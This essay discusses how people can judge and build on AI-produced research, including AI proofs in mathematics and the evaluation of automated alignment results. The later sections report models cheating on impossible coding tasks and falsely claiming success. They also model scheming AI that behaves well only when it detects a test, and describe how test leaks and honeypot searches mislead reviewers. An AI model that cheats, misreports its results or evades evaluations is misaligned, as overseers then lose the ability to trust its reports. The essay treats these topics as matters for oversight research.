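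The reviewers had seen the full papers, so some of their low scores may reflect problems that were not visible in the proposals. But when other experts judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the papers, the models still approved about 65% of the ones those experts considered weak. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) found that training models on past verdicts worked better than giving them instructions. They reduced papers in eight social sciences to a research question and its theoretical background, then trained small models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each one. The best model in each field was right between 55% and 85.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

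In management research, Gong and colleagues compared the models with 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The best trained model placed 59.2% of the papers in the correct tier. The experts' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties, and 11 leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. The trained models were also more accurate when they were more confident, and across the eight fields they were right about 95% of the time on the 10% of papers they were most confident about.

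Gong and colleagues call this judgment collective tacit knowledge, because individual reviewers often disagree while the publishing system sorts papers fairly consistently. But a journal's tier also reflects fashion and prestige, so a model could predict it without recognising good research. The models' scores also depended on wording. When Gong and colleagues shortened the descriptions, a small model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while a larger model's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

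### Judgment without stated reasons

In all of these training studies, models learned more from verdicts alone than from explanations. When Gong and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning to the correct tier, it reached 40.3%, well below the models that learned only from the tiers. Wen and colleagues got 77% by training on outcomes alone and 48% when they added written reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar gap for a much smaller model, which was right 77.1% of the time after training on outcomes but 37.5% after training on reasons.

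It may still be possible to write good reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the 2025 study when its predictions were little better than chance, so that reasoning probably contained few good reasons. In the follow-up, only 170 training examples had reasons taken from papers, while 10,619 had outcomes alone, so the two results can't be compared fairly.

Further training that rewarded correct answers brought the small model back to about 71% while it continued to write reasons. The reasons stayed coherent in one version but became superficial in another. For example, the model cited an idea's recency as a reason to prefer it when nothing in the description gave a date. Yet this second version scored higher than any of the others on the test pairs from the 2025 study, at 67.5%, so its explanations did not convey whatever it had learned about ideas.

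If judgment can be learned this way, enough examples with known outcomes can pass it on, without anyone putting it into words and without the personal contact that Collins's physicists seemed to need. People learn from cases too, but more slowly. The experts in the 2025 study took about nine minutes per pair. At that speed, 6,000 pairs would take about 910 hours, or 23 working weeks. Nobody has tested whether a person who did this would gain the same skill as the model.

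Handing people the trained model itself is much quicker. They could then use its verdicts to decide what to run first, but Wen and colleagues describe their system as a black box that offers little else. Users also might not notice when the model's judgment goes out of date. Gong and colleagues trained one model on papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on papers from 2025 onwards. It rated about 50% more papers as exceptional than it should have, apparently because journals had become more selective.

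### Reaching a result with fewer experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) treated taste as the ability to solve a problem with fewer experiments. They gave 20 models eight machine-learning problems in areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

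The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed about 17 hours to match 40 hours of an expert's experiments. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

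The models' final scores have grown much more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Progress usually slows towards the end of a run, so even a small lead in score can save many hours. This may explain much of the difference in growth.

The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. An AI reviewer found no components that were new to the literature in 540 of their final submissions, but it found none in the experts' submissions either. The lack of invention may therefore be due more to the problems or the 40-hour limit than to the models.

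### Why the scores disagree

The results for the best AI system and for people look very different depending on the standard.

| Meaning of taste | Test | Best AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Pairs of safety proposals (Baig and colleagues) | 60% | 77% |
| Prediction of what will work | 45 pairs of published ideas (Wen and colleagues) | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| Efficient experimenting | Eight research problems (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 2.3 | 1 |

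The age of the models does not explain the disagreement, because Claude Opus 5 scored close to chance on the safety proposals but had a compute multiplier of 1.12 on four of the research problems, about level with the best experts.

More likely, the tests measure different abilities. On the research problems, a model received a fixed goal, saw a score after each experiment and could change course. The safety proposals required it to decide what was worth doing, with no feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they did not measure the choice of problem. When they hid the score from the model on four problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts could still see the score, but the result suggests that quick feedback accounts for a good part of the models' success.

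Foresight has also improved more slowly than efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict an experiment's score before it ran. The best model closed about half the gap between a baseline that assumes the last score will repeat and the best possible forecast. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030. Much of the rapid gain in efficiency therefore probably comes from responding well to results.

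The standards may also conflict, because a model that disagrees with ten safety researchers could still be right. Nobody has carried out the proposals to find out. We therefore know little about how skilled models are at the kind of judgment most relevant to the many fuzzy tasks in alignment, since their efficiency on problems with a clear score is poor evidence of that skill.

### Trying many ideas instead of choosing well

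Anthropic's AARs beat human baselines by trying very many methods, which suggests that quick experiments might make taste unnecessary. This depends on how long each experiment takes. Suppose one of ten ideas is good. A researcher with perfect taste tries it first, while one who picks at random needs 5.5 attempts on average. Picking at random therefore adds a little over two hours if each attempt takes half an hour, but four and a half months if each takes a month on a production model.

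In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent gains from choosing its experiments well, using 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step, their agent wrote 15 possible programs and ran one. When it chose at random, it reached an average score of 0.684 in 24 hours, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. When a model read the programs and chose among them, the score rose to 0.711, and when the model could also run five-minute trials before choosing, it rose to 0.729. Both versions matched the random agent's final score after about 15 hours, saving more than a third of the computing.

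Trials also did better than reasoning alone in a separate test, in which models had to predict which of two programs would lead to the better result. With reasoning alone, three leading models were right between 65% and 67% of the time. Accuracy was 79% with five minutes of experiments and 84% with four hours. But Foster and colleagues found that the design of the trials mattered. Trials on all the data were more reliable than trials on a sample, and leaving out the schedule that adjusts the learning rate made trials much less reliable. An agent therefore still needs some judgment to know which shortcuts will mislead it.

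Extra attempts do not always help. In one comparison by Jaffe and Sherburn, Opus 4.8 ran about three times as many training runs when it did everything itself as when it directed a separate coding agent. It did no better, although it also checked its score about half as often. Zhong and colleagues found that groups of agents up to 17 times larger still levelled off well below the human level. Agents also tend to repeat each other. For one of Kanke's papers, the four larger models each worked both alone and as a team, and all eight attempts began with the same check of the paper's argument.

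Making many varied attempts can replace much of research taste when each attempt takes few resources and the score measures what people care about. But making more attempts cannot establish whether a score for honesty, for example, really measures honesty.

### What an agent's taste means for a handoff

If an agent found its method by testing 150 methods and keeping the one that scored best, it may have no useful intuition to pass on. It can still give a plausible explanation of why the method works, but that explanation may have played no part in finding the method. In that case, the people who receive the result lose little if they don't get the agent's reasoning. They need the list of attempts and scores, and they have to judge for themselves why the best method did well and whether it will work elsewhere.

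An agent that needs far fewer experiments than an expert, however, has probably made some good choices, and the judgment behind them could be worth having. People can look for signs of that judgment in the record. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down the score it expected and the result that would make it stop. If such predictions mostly come true, they are good evidence of insight, as Checkhov's predictions were for the Glasgow group.

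Human judgment needs checking too, given how experts did at picking winners from published ideas. But people can bring at least one useful habit. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start.

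## Is a checked result enough if nobody yet understands it?

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that nobody understands, so people can be sure that an AI's result is correct without knowing the thinking behind it. They have had many chances to find out how much that matters, because AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

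### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any number *s* greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only at points with real part 1/2. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If Riemann was right, a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*.

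On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalisation to a family of related functions. Instead of a paper, he posted a four-page note and the complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so that a computer can check every step. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct a day after the announcement.

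In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the note at length. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a much simpler setting, so he steered Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, and Claude then got ahead of him. His example comes from an older proof of a similar hypothesis, which makes something vanish many times at the same point. There is no obvious way to do this with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √*X* links for a sum over primes of length *X*.

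Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", the Hindustan Times reported. He had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* he later said this was a joke. He conceded that the code was full of garbage, and he expects much of it to be unnecessary.

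The code contained every logical step, so it was more than a bare result. But it gave readers almost no help in seeing which steps mattered or why anyone would try them. Only one of the files had any comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

### What Lean can and cannot check

A small program called the kernel checks the proof. It accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so a persuasive style or a famous author makes no difference. A wrong proof could still get through if the kernel had a bug, or if the code assumed something without proving it. Rubinstein therefore ran a second, independently written kernel on all 1,484,729 declarations behind the main theorems, and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers that are formally proven never to accept an incorrect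 proof.

Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians care about. If someone defined the zeta function wrongly, the code might prove a true statement about a function of no interest, so a person has to read the statement and its definitions. This was fairly easy here because Mathlib already had an expert-reviewed definition of the hypothesis, as Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains. To trust the result, people needed to understand a few definitions but not the 17 million lines.

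A checked result is enough for some purposes, even if nobody yet understands it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition without reading Alpöge's proof.

### Outrage and congratulations

Few mathematicians doubted the result. James Maynard of Oxford, a leading expert on prime numbers, was 98 or 99% certain of it. The argument was over whether Alpöge should have released a proof he could not explain. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University as saying that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer it. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Terence Tao of UCLA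 said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof and compared it to strip-mining.

Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, although he tells his own students that understanding is the goal. He pictured a library that holds every possible book, in which Alpöge had found the volume with the proof. Alpöge did not claim to have written it in the traditional sense, and in Calegari's view, work on the hypothesis could now begin.

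### Thurston and the emptying of a field

*On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, is a well-known statement of the critics' view. Thurston observed that one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, while the same proof takes an hour to present in a talk to the subfield and hours or days to read as a 15- or 20-page paper. In conversation, people draw and gesture, and they already know each other's ways of thinking. A writer has to translate ideas into symbols and logic, and the reader has to translate them back. Thurston concluded that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds of a community and that documents only support it.

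As a young man, Thurston worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several major theorems and published the most important ones, but the papers didn't convey the understanding behind them. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised students not to enter it, and some told Thurston, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Yet he thought many good questions remained.

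Thurston partly blamed his own papers. They relied on background and insights that most readers didn't share, in a young subfield that had no standard background yet, and students found them discouraging. He also blamed the practice of giving mathematicians credit mostly for proving theorems, because newcomers saw little credit left to earn. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lectures, notes and explaining how he thought, and many others joined in.

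This supports the tacit knowledge argument, since most readers couldn't extend the proofs even though they were correct and published. But it is one man's recollection some twenty years later, and it doesn't separate the effects of missing background and missing credit. Both could matter for AI results, because when an AI proves a theorem first, no person can earn the credit for working it out.

### Generating, verifying and digesting a proof

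In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao divides the work on a proof into generating, verifying and digesting it. Digesting a proof means finding its main ideas, connecting them with earlier work, seeing how someone could have thought of them, and working out which questions they open up. When people did all three by hand, anyone who spent months finding a proof had usually also digested much of it. Tao said in May 2026 that AI has sped up generating and verifying proofs but not digesting them.

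His example is a correct ten-page proof that GPT wrote for a problem from Paul Erdős's list. One of its key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a classical result about primes. A human author would have cited the theorem by name, but GPT proved it from scratch without naming it, so a reader could easily mistake a standard result for the main idea of the proof.

More polish can make a checked result harder to understand. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, points out that human authors tend to leave traces of the steps they found hard, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma. These traces show readers where to slow down, and he counts them among the main ways a field passes on its tacit knowledge. An AI-polished text may present the hard and easy steps in the same smooth prose. Tao learned Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through his difficult papers, which suggests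 that an able and persistent reader can pick up some tacit knowledge from print.

Tao proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By that rule, Alpöge should have waited. But waiting would have held up everyone else who wanted to digest the proof, and they made a good deal of progress in the next ten days.

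### Ten days with the Riemann proof

Volunteers first tried to shorten the code automatically by deleting everything the main theorems don't use. This removed only about 8% of the lines, and the trimmed version never compiled. ITHome reports that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds the tools that the argument needs.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues published a version rewritten by Claude that was more than 99% shorter. They expanded the definitions into a single flat proof, simplified it across file boundaries, and then reorganized it. Some parts needed new arguments. Sernau said he could reveal little else about the method. An outsider with a $100 ChatGPT plan claimed to be about 70% of the way through a similar rewrite when Anthropic published, so the work may not have required access to Anthropic's people or models.

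Meanwhile, other mathematicians began rewriting the argument in ordinary prose, much of it drafted by AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several of these efforts, including one by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University.

| Version | Length | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code, 20 November | About 17 million lines | Nearly all explanation |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses on which its argument depends |
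| Sernau's Lean code, 25 November | 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a readable version | A mathematician who had read it through |
| Adriazola's account, late November | 73 pages | Proofs of the steps it takes on trust |

Mathematicians were still working out why the method succeeds when Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to zeta functions for whole families of number systems. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check found exactly the three unproved assumptions that Axiom had declared. Axiom takes these from published theorems, and someone still had to confirm that the code states them correctly. If AI systems can build on a method before people fully understand it, human understanding may limit extension less than the tacit knowledge argument implies.

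Criticism was also quick. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and, by his own account, had not finished. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. They did not share Masullo's intuitions, but they had his full argument and an exact standard for what counts as an error.

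Producing proofs faster could still do harm in the long run. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians develop their taste, and find new conjectures, by struggling with open problems. If AI solves the problems first, fewer people may learn to judge which of its results matter. It is too early to tell whether this will happen.

### Experts who improved on AI proofs

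Several other AI results reached experts as written mathematics, and the experts did far more than check them. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) started from an algorithm that Claude had discovered. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and in all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), it is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network. The best methods had taken roughly *n*² and *n*³ steps, and researchers across a branch of computer science had assumed that nobody could lower these exponents.

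Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, reaching exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995, and used it to speed up many other problems. They were unusually well prepared to do this. Both had helped set earlier records for fast matrix multiplication, and Vassilevska Williams had co-written some of the reductions that turn a faster algorithm for one problem into faster algorithms for others. They had also tried approaches like Claude's, but with different algebraic identities, and had not succeeded. Claude's algorithm uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which turned out to have the right structure. Handoffs usually leave out failed attempts, but these two had already made relevant ones themselves.

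The core of the algorithm computes selected entries of a product of two matrices without computing the rest. Suppose the first matrix has *n* rows and *d* columns, the second has *d* rows and *n* columns, and only *n*²/*d* entries of the product matter. Each entry takes *d* multiplications, so computing them one by one takes about *n*² steps, and just writing out the whole product takes as many. When *d* is small enough compared with *n*, the method in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) takes only about *n*²/*d*^(1/4) steps.

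They compute each entry by adding six products from a shared pool and subtracting one product used only for that entry. Each product in the pool serves *k* entries, and they can choose *k*. The pool therefore needs only 6/*k* as many products as the full output has entries.

Karingula and Lovett finished this simpler proof, with weaker exponents, nine days after the date of the paper they started from. A large group of AI agents and ChatGPT helped them, and they thank Vassilevska Williams for comments, so they had some personal contact as well as the text. They also used the reductions from 3SUM and shortest paths as "black boxes", without proving them again, so even experts extending a result need not understand every part of it.

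Matrix multiplication is a similar case. In a preprint dated 2 October 2026, OpenAI proved that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes at most about *n*^(9/4) steps, down from about *n*^2.37. The proof used a theory Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s. It showed that algorithms this fast exist but did not construct them.

Outside researchers filled this gap the same month. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm, although its hidden constants are far too large for practical use. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends the proof to other number systems and to rectangular matrices, and proves that no combination of the same ingredients can give a better bound. By 9 November, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) had removed part of Strassen's machinery from the argument.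 These researchers worked from OpenAI's written proof and knew the theory behind it, so they could tell which parts it needed.

Radziwiłł, who had complained that the Riemann proof doesn't explain why, had an easier time with an earlier AI proof. In October OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance away from the edges of the strip where they can occur. Superinteressante reports that the paper was 49 pages long and that, a few weeks later, Radziwiłł said he had reduced the argument to half a page. But he already knew some of the ideas, because the proof drew on techniques that he and Alexander Dunn had developed, according to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026).

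These cases count against a strong version of the tacit knowledge argument, that people cannot reliably extend results they did not discover. They show much less about how often people succeed, because the problems were famous enough to attract leading specialists and failed attempts to build on an AI's proof seldom become papers. In May, Tao counted about 20 AI-generated solutions waiting for assessment on the Erdős problems website, some from people who said they had no time to check them. Those solutions may be no harder to extend, but people will extend them only if they want to read them.

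### Conditions that alignment research often lacks

A complete proof contains everything its conclusion depends on, so it doesn't matter how many times the AI failed before finding it. Failed attempts do matter when an AAR claims from experiments that a training method reduces deception, because the best of many noisy scores is probably too high. It is therefore much safer for experts to go without an AI's failed proofs than without its failed experiments.

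The experts on matrix multiplication also already knew the well-developed theory behind the proof they were reading. Alignment is a much younger field, and the safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues often disagreed about which proposals were better. In this respect, alignment resembles the study of foliations in the 1970s, when papers had no standard background to rely on.

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says even without a proof, whereas the claim that a model is honest has no agreed formal statement for a program like Lean to check. People can still rerun an AAR's code if they have the data and computing power. Researchers who have tried something similar and failed are probably best placed to build on its method, because they can see what the AAR did differently.

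## Can people judge alignment results without the background behind them?

Even after people rerun an AAR's code, they have to decide what the benchmark score implies about a model that a company wants to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automating alignment research will make this decision harder, even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. They fear that a wrong safety assessment could look convincing and pass human review.

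### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

The argument rests mainly on two fuzzy tasks in a safety assessment: judging whether a proxy measures what matters, and combining many pieces of evidence that may depend on one another. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, which people rarely get wrong even though nobody can write a complete rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to err systematically on these two tasks, so adding reviewers with the same bias would not help. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, shared the mistaken belief that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, and it took an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 to change their minds.

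Errors in AI-produced research are likely to be harder to find than errors in human research. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Many agents also share the same weights and training data, so one flaw can affect all their work.

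These reasons are plausible, but there is little evidence for them so far. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. This shows that models sometimes present failure as success, but people can still catch many such cases fairly easily. A more informative test would give safety researchers faulty AI work, without telling them which parts are faulty, and count what they miss. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes such an experiment, but its author has not run it and now doubts that the design would work.

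### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, to show how combining evidence can mislead. A reader who treats the papers as independent would conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and if that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong.

They give no figures, so the following numbers are invented. Before any testing, people put the chance that the model is scheming at 20%. A model that isn't scheming passes every study. A scheming model passes each study half the time if it can't tell a test from real use. If it can tell, it behaves well in tests and passes them all. All the studies rely on the assumption that it can't tell, which has a 10% chance of being wrong.

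After *n* passes, the chance of scheming is

0.2 × *L* ÷ (0.2 × *L* + 0.8)

where *L* is the chance that a scheming model passes all *n* studies. If the studies were independent, *L* would be 1/2ⁿ. With the shared assumption, it is 0.9/2ⁿ + 0.1.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming given the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
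| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After ten passes, the real risk is about 1 in 41 (2.4%), but someone who treats the studies as independent will put it at about 1 in 4,100. Another 90 studies of the same kind would barely change the real risk. But one study that doesn't depend on the assumption, perhaps one that looks inside the model for signs of hidden aims, would cut it to about 1.2% if a scheming model had a 50% chance of passing.

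Readers who know that AI research is unreliable can't fully correct for this by discounting each study separately. Suppose cautious readers assume that a scheming model would pass each study 70% of the time instead of 50%. After ten passes they will put the risk at 0.7%, less than a third of the true figure, and their estimate will keep falling towards zero as more studies arrive. They have to discount the studies as a group, which requires knowing what the studies have in common.

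Sometimes the link between pieces of evidence is obvious, as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. In other cases the link is a bias of the human reviewers or a concept that everyone in the field takes for granted. Safety engineers draw networks of these dependencies, which helps with the ones they know about. An agent could instead pick out a few key papers, leaving less to combine, but then people have to trust its choice.

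### What a critic needs to know

The example gives a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, but a real critic has to estimate that chance. The estimate depends on whether anyone tested the assumption, doubted it or never thought about it. The papers may not mention any of this, so the critic may need tacit knowledge to make the estimate.

Suppose the agent once disguised a test more carefully, saw the model behave worse, and went back to the old test because the new results were noisy. A critic who knew this might raise the chance that the assumption is wrong to 50%, which would make the risk after ten passes 11%. If the agent had instead tested the assumption thoroughly and found that it held, the critic might lower that chance to 1%, which would make the risk 0.3%, even though the ten papers could be identical in both cases.

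Bowkis and colleagues make part of this point. They warn that research outputs can share assumptions nobody has identified, and they note that even routine automated testing involves many judgment calls, such as which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read a transcript. The claim that reviewers go wrong because they lack the agent's intuitions or don't know about its failed attempts is an inference from their paper, which does not argue for it. Their own claim is in one respect more pessimistic, since it implies that people could misjudge the evidence even with the full record.

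They come closest to the tacit knowledge argument in a list of proposed experiments. One is to take the code, intermediate documents and meeting notes from a finished research project and compare how well agents and people can continue it. Running it with and without the notes would show how much the background helps.

There is some evidence that critics have trouble noticing what a paper leaves out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting important passages. The best AI reviewer found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of pre-registration (a plan filed before the study) and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. None of the reviews mentioned the possibility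 of unreported measures.

Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about the deleted passages, but did not test any people. Psychologists also expect to see what those passages contained, so a checklist could have prompted the question. Alignment research has fewer settled expectations of this kind, and a critic is unlikely to notice that a failed run is missing if such runs usually go unreported.

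### Judging the work and judging how it was made

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation of research, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. A physicist deciding whether to trust a string theory textbook could work through its claims, while someone without the mathematics could look into the authors' reputation and the peer review.

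In practice, people usually judge a result by both the output itself and the process that produced it. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but that is good evidence only if the suspect couldn't have invented such a story, and a superintelligent suspect could have. People rarely judge the output alone. One exception is checking that two numbers are the factors of a third, because anyone can multiply them, wherever they came from. Computer-checked proofs come close to this, but safety assessments do not.

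Background knowledge matters even when people look only at the output. Suppose an agent reports that a model misbehaved in a honeypot, a situation designed to tempt it into misbehaving. The essay *Automation collapse* points out that the agent may have searched through paraphrases of a harmless prompt until one happened to make the model misbehave. The misbehaviour is real but weak evidence of the model's aims, because a prompt like that would hardly ever come up in ordinary use. A critic needs to know in detail how the agent found the honeypot to judge what it shows.

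In process-focused evaluation, reviewers need background on the agent more than on the experiment. A reviewer of human research can usually assume that a colleague was honestly trying to get the right answer. To find out whether an AI system deserves similar trust, Carlsmith suggests studying how its behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to harder ones, and trying to read its reasoning or internal workings. Neither method requires the reviewer to share the agent's feel for the problem. The Glasgow physicists trusted Checkhov long before they could do what he did. This kind of trust helps people decide how far to believe a result, but it doesn't help them find a particular flaw in it.

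Relying on tests of the finished product also requires an argument. If an agent invents a new way to train safe models, people could ignore its reasoning and test the resulting models. According to *Automation collapse*, they would still need to explain why passing those tests shows that a model is safe, and that explanation would need as much scrutiny as any method designed by people. If they rely on the agent's explanation instead, they have to be able to check it.

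### Reasons for optimism

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* applies this idea to training AI agents. Graders would score how well agents weigh evidence and identify uncertainties, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. The graders would not need to know the right answers. With luck, the agents would apply the same habits to questions too hard for anyone to grade. The paper acknowledges that this fails if the agents are already badly misaligned.

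The main doubt about the plan, which the same post describes, is that judging work may be only a little easier than producing it. In 2021, alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated at length how suddenly AI would advance, and many readers couldn't tell who was right. A commenter adds that when a model writes an unusual algorithm, finding the subtle mistakes seems to take longer than writing the code from scratch. How much easier judging is therefore depends on the task and on whether the mistakes are visible.

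Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling strong work from weak. A team that thinks it knows why a model lies can predict how the model will behave in a new setting and then test that prediction. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over biologists, because they can alter a model, inspect its internals and repeat an experiment at computer speed. Carlsmith worries more about conceptual work, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Such work includes describing new ways that AI could go wrong and putting together a safety case. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of judging conceptual work.

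The AAR experiments support the first part of this plan, since the agents made progress on problems with measurable scores. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which reports the ten-failure experiment, acknowledges that its tests are only proxies and that the results may not extend to open-ended research.

However, Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely try something, see what happens and adjust. Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely give a very powerful model the chance to seize control, but points out that people make confident predictions about untested cases all the time. For example, you can be sure that a friend won't stab you if you hand them a kitchen knife, even if you've never handed them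 one before. But that confidence rests on years of evidence about your friend and a good idea of what people are like.

### AI systems as critics

Other AI systems can help with the criticism, but the choice of system matters a great deal. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the top two systems found 77% and 81% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers, while two smaller systems built specially to review such papers found less than 3%.

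Planted errors may differ from natural ones, but scientists have also judged AI reviews of ordinary papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers could make only five criticisms per paper, which may have kept them to their best points. Even so, about a quarter of their criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made.

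Many of the AI reviewers' mistaken criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, or from losing track of material spread over long papers and supplementary files. Together, the three AI reviewers made only 46% of the human reviewers' specific criticisms, although they commented on most of the same parts of the papers. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can complement human ones but not replace them. The models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

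### Why not hand the results to another AI?

If AI systems are good critics, perhaps people don't need the background. An AAR could hand its research to another copy of the same model, which would share its habits and intuitions and could read the entire record. The tacit knowledge argument would then apply only to people, who could leave the research to the AI systems that understand it.

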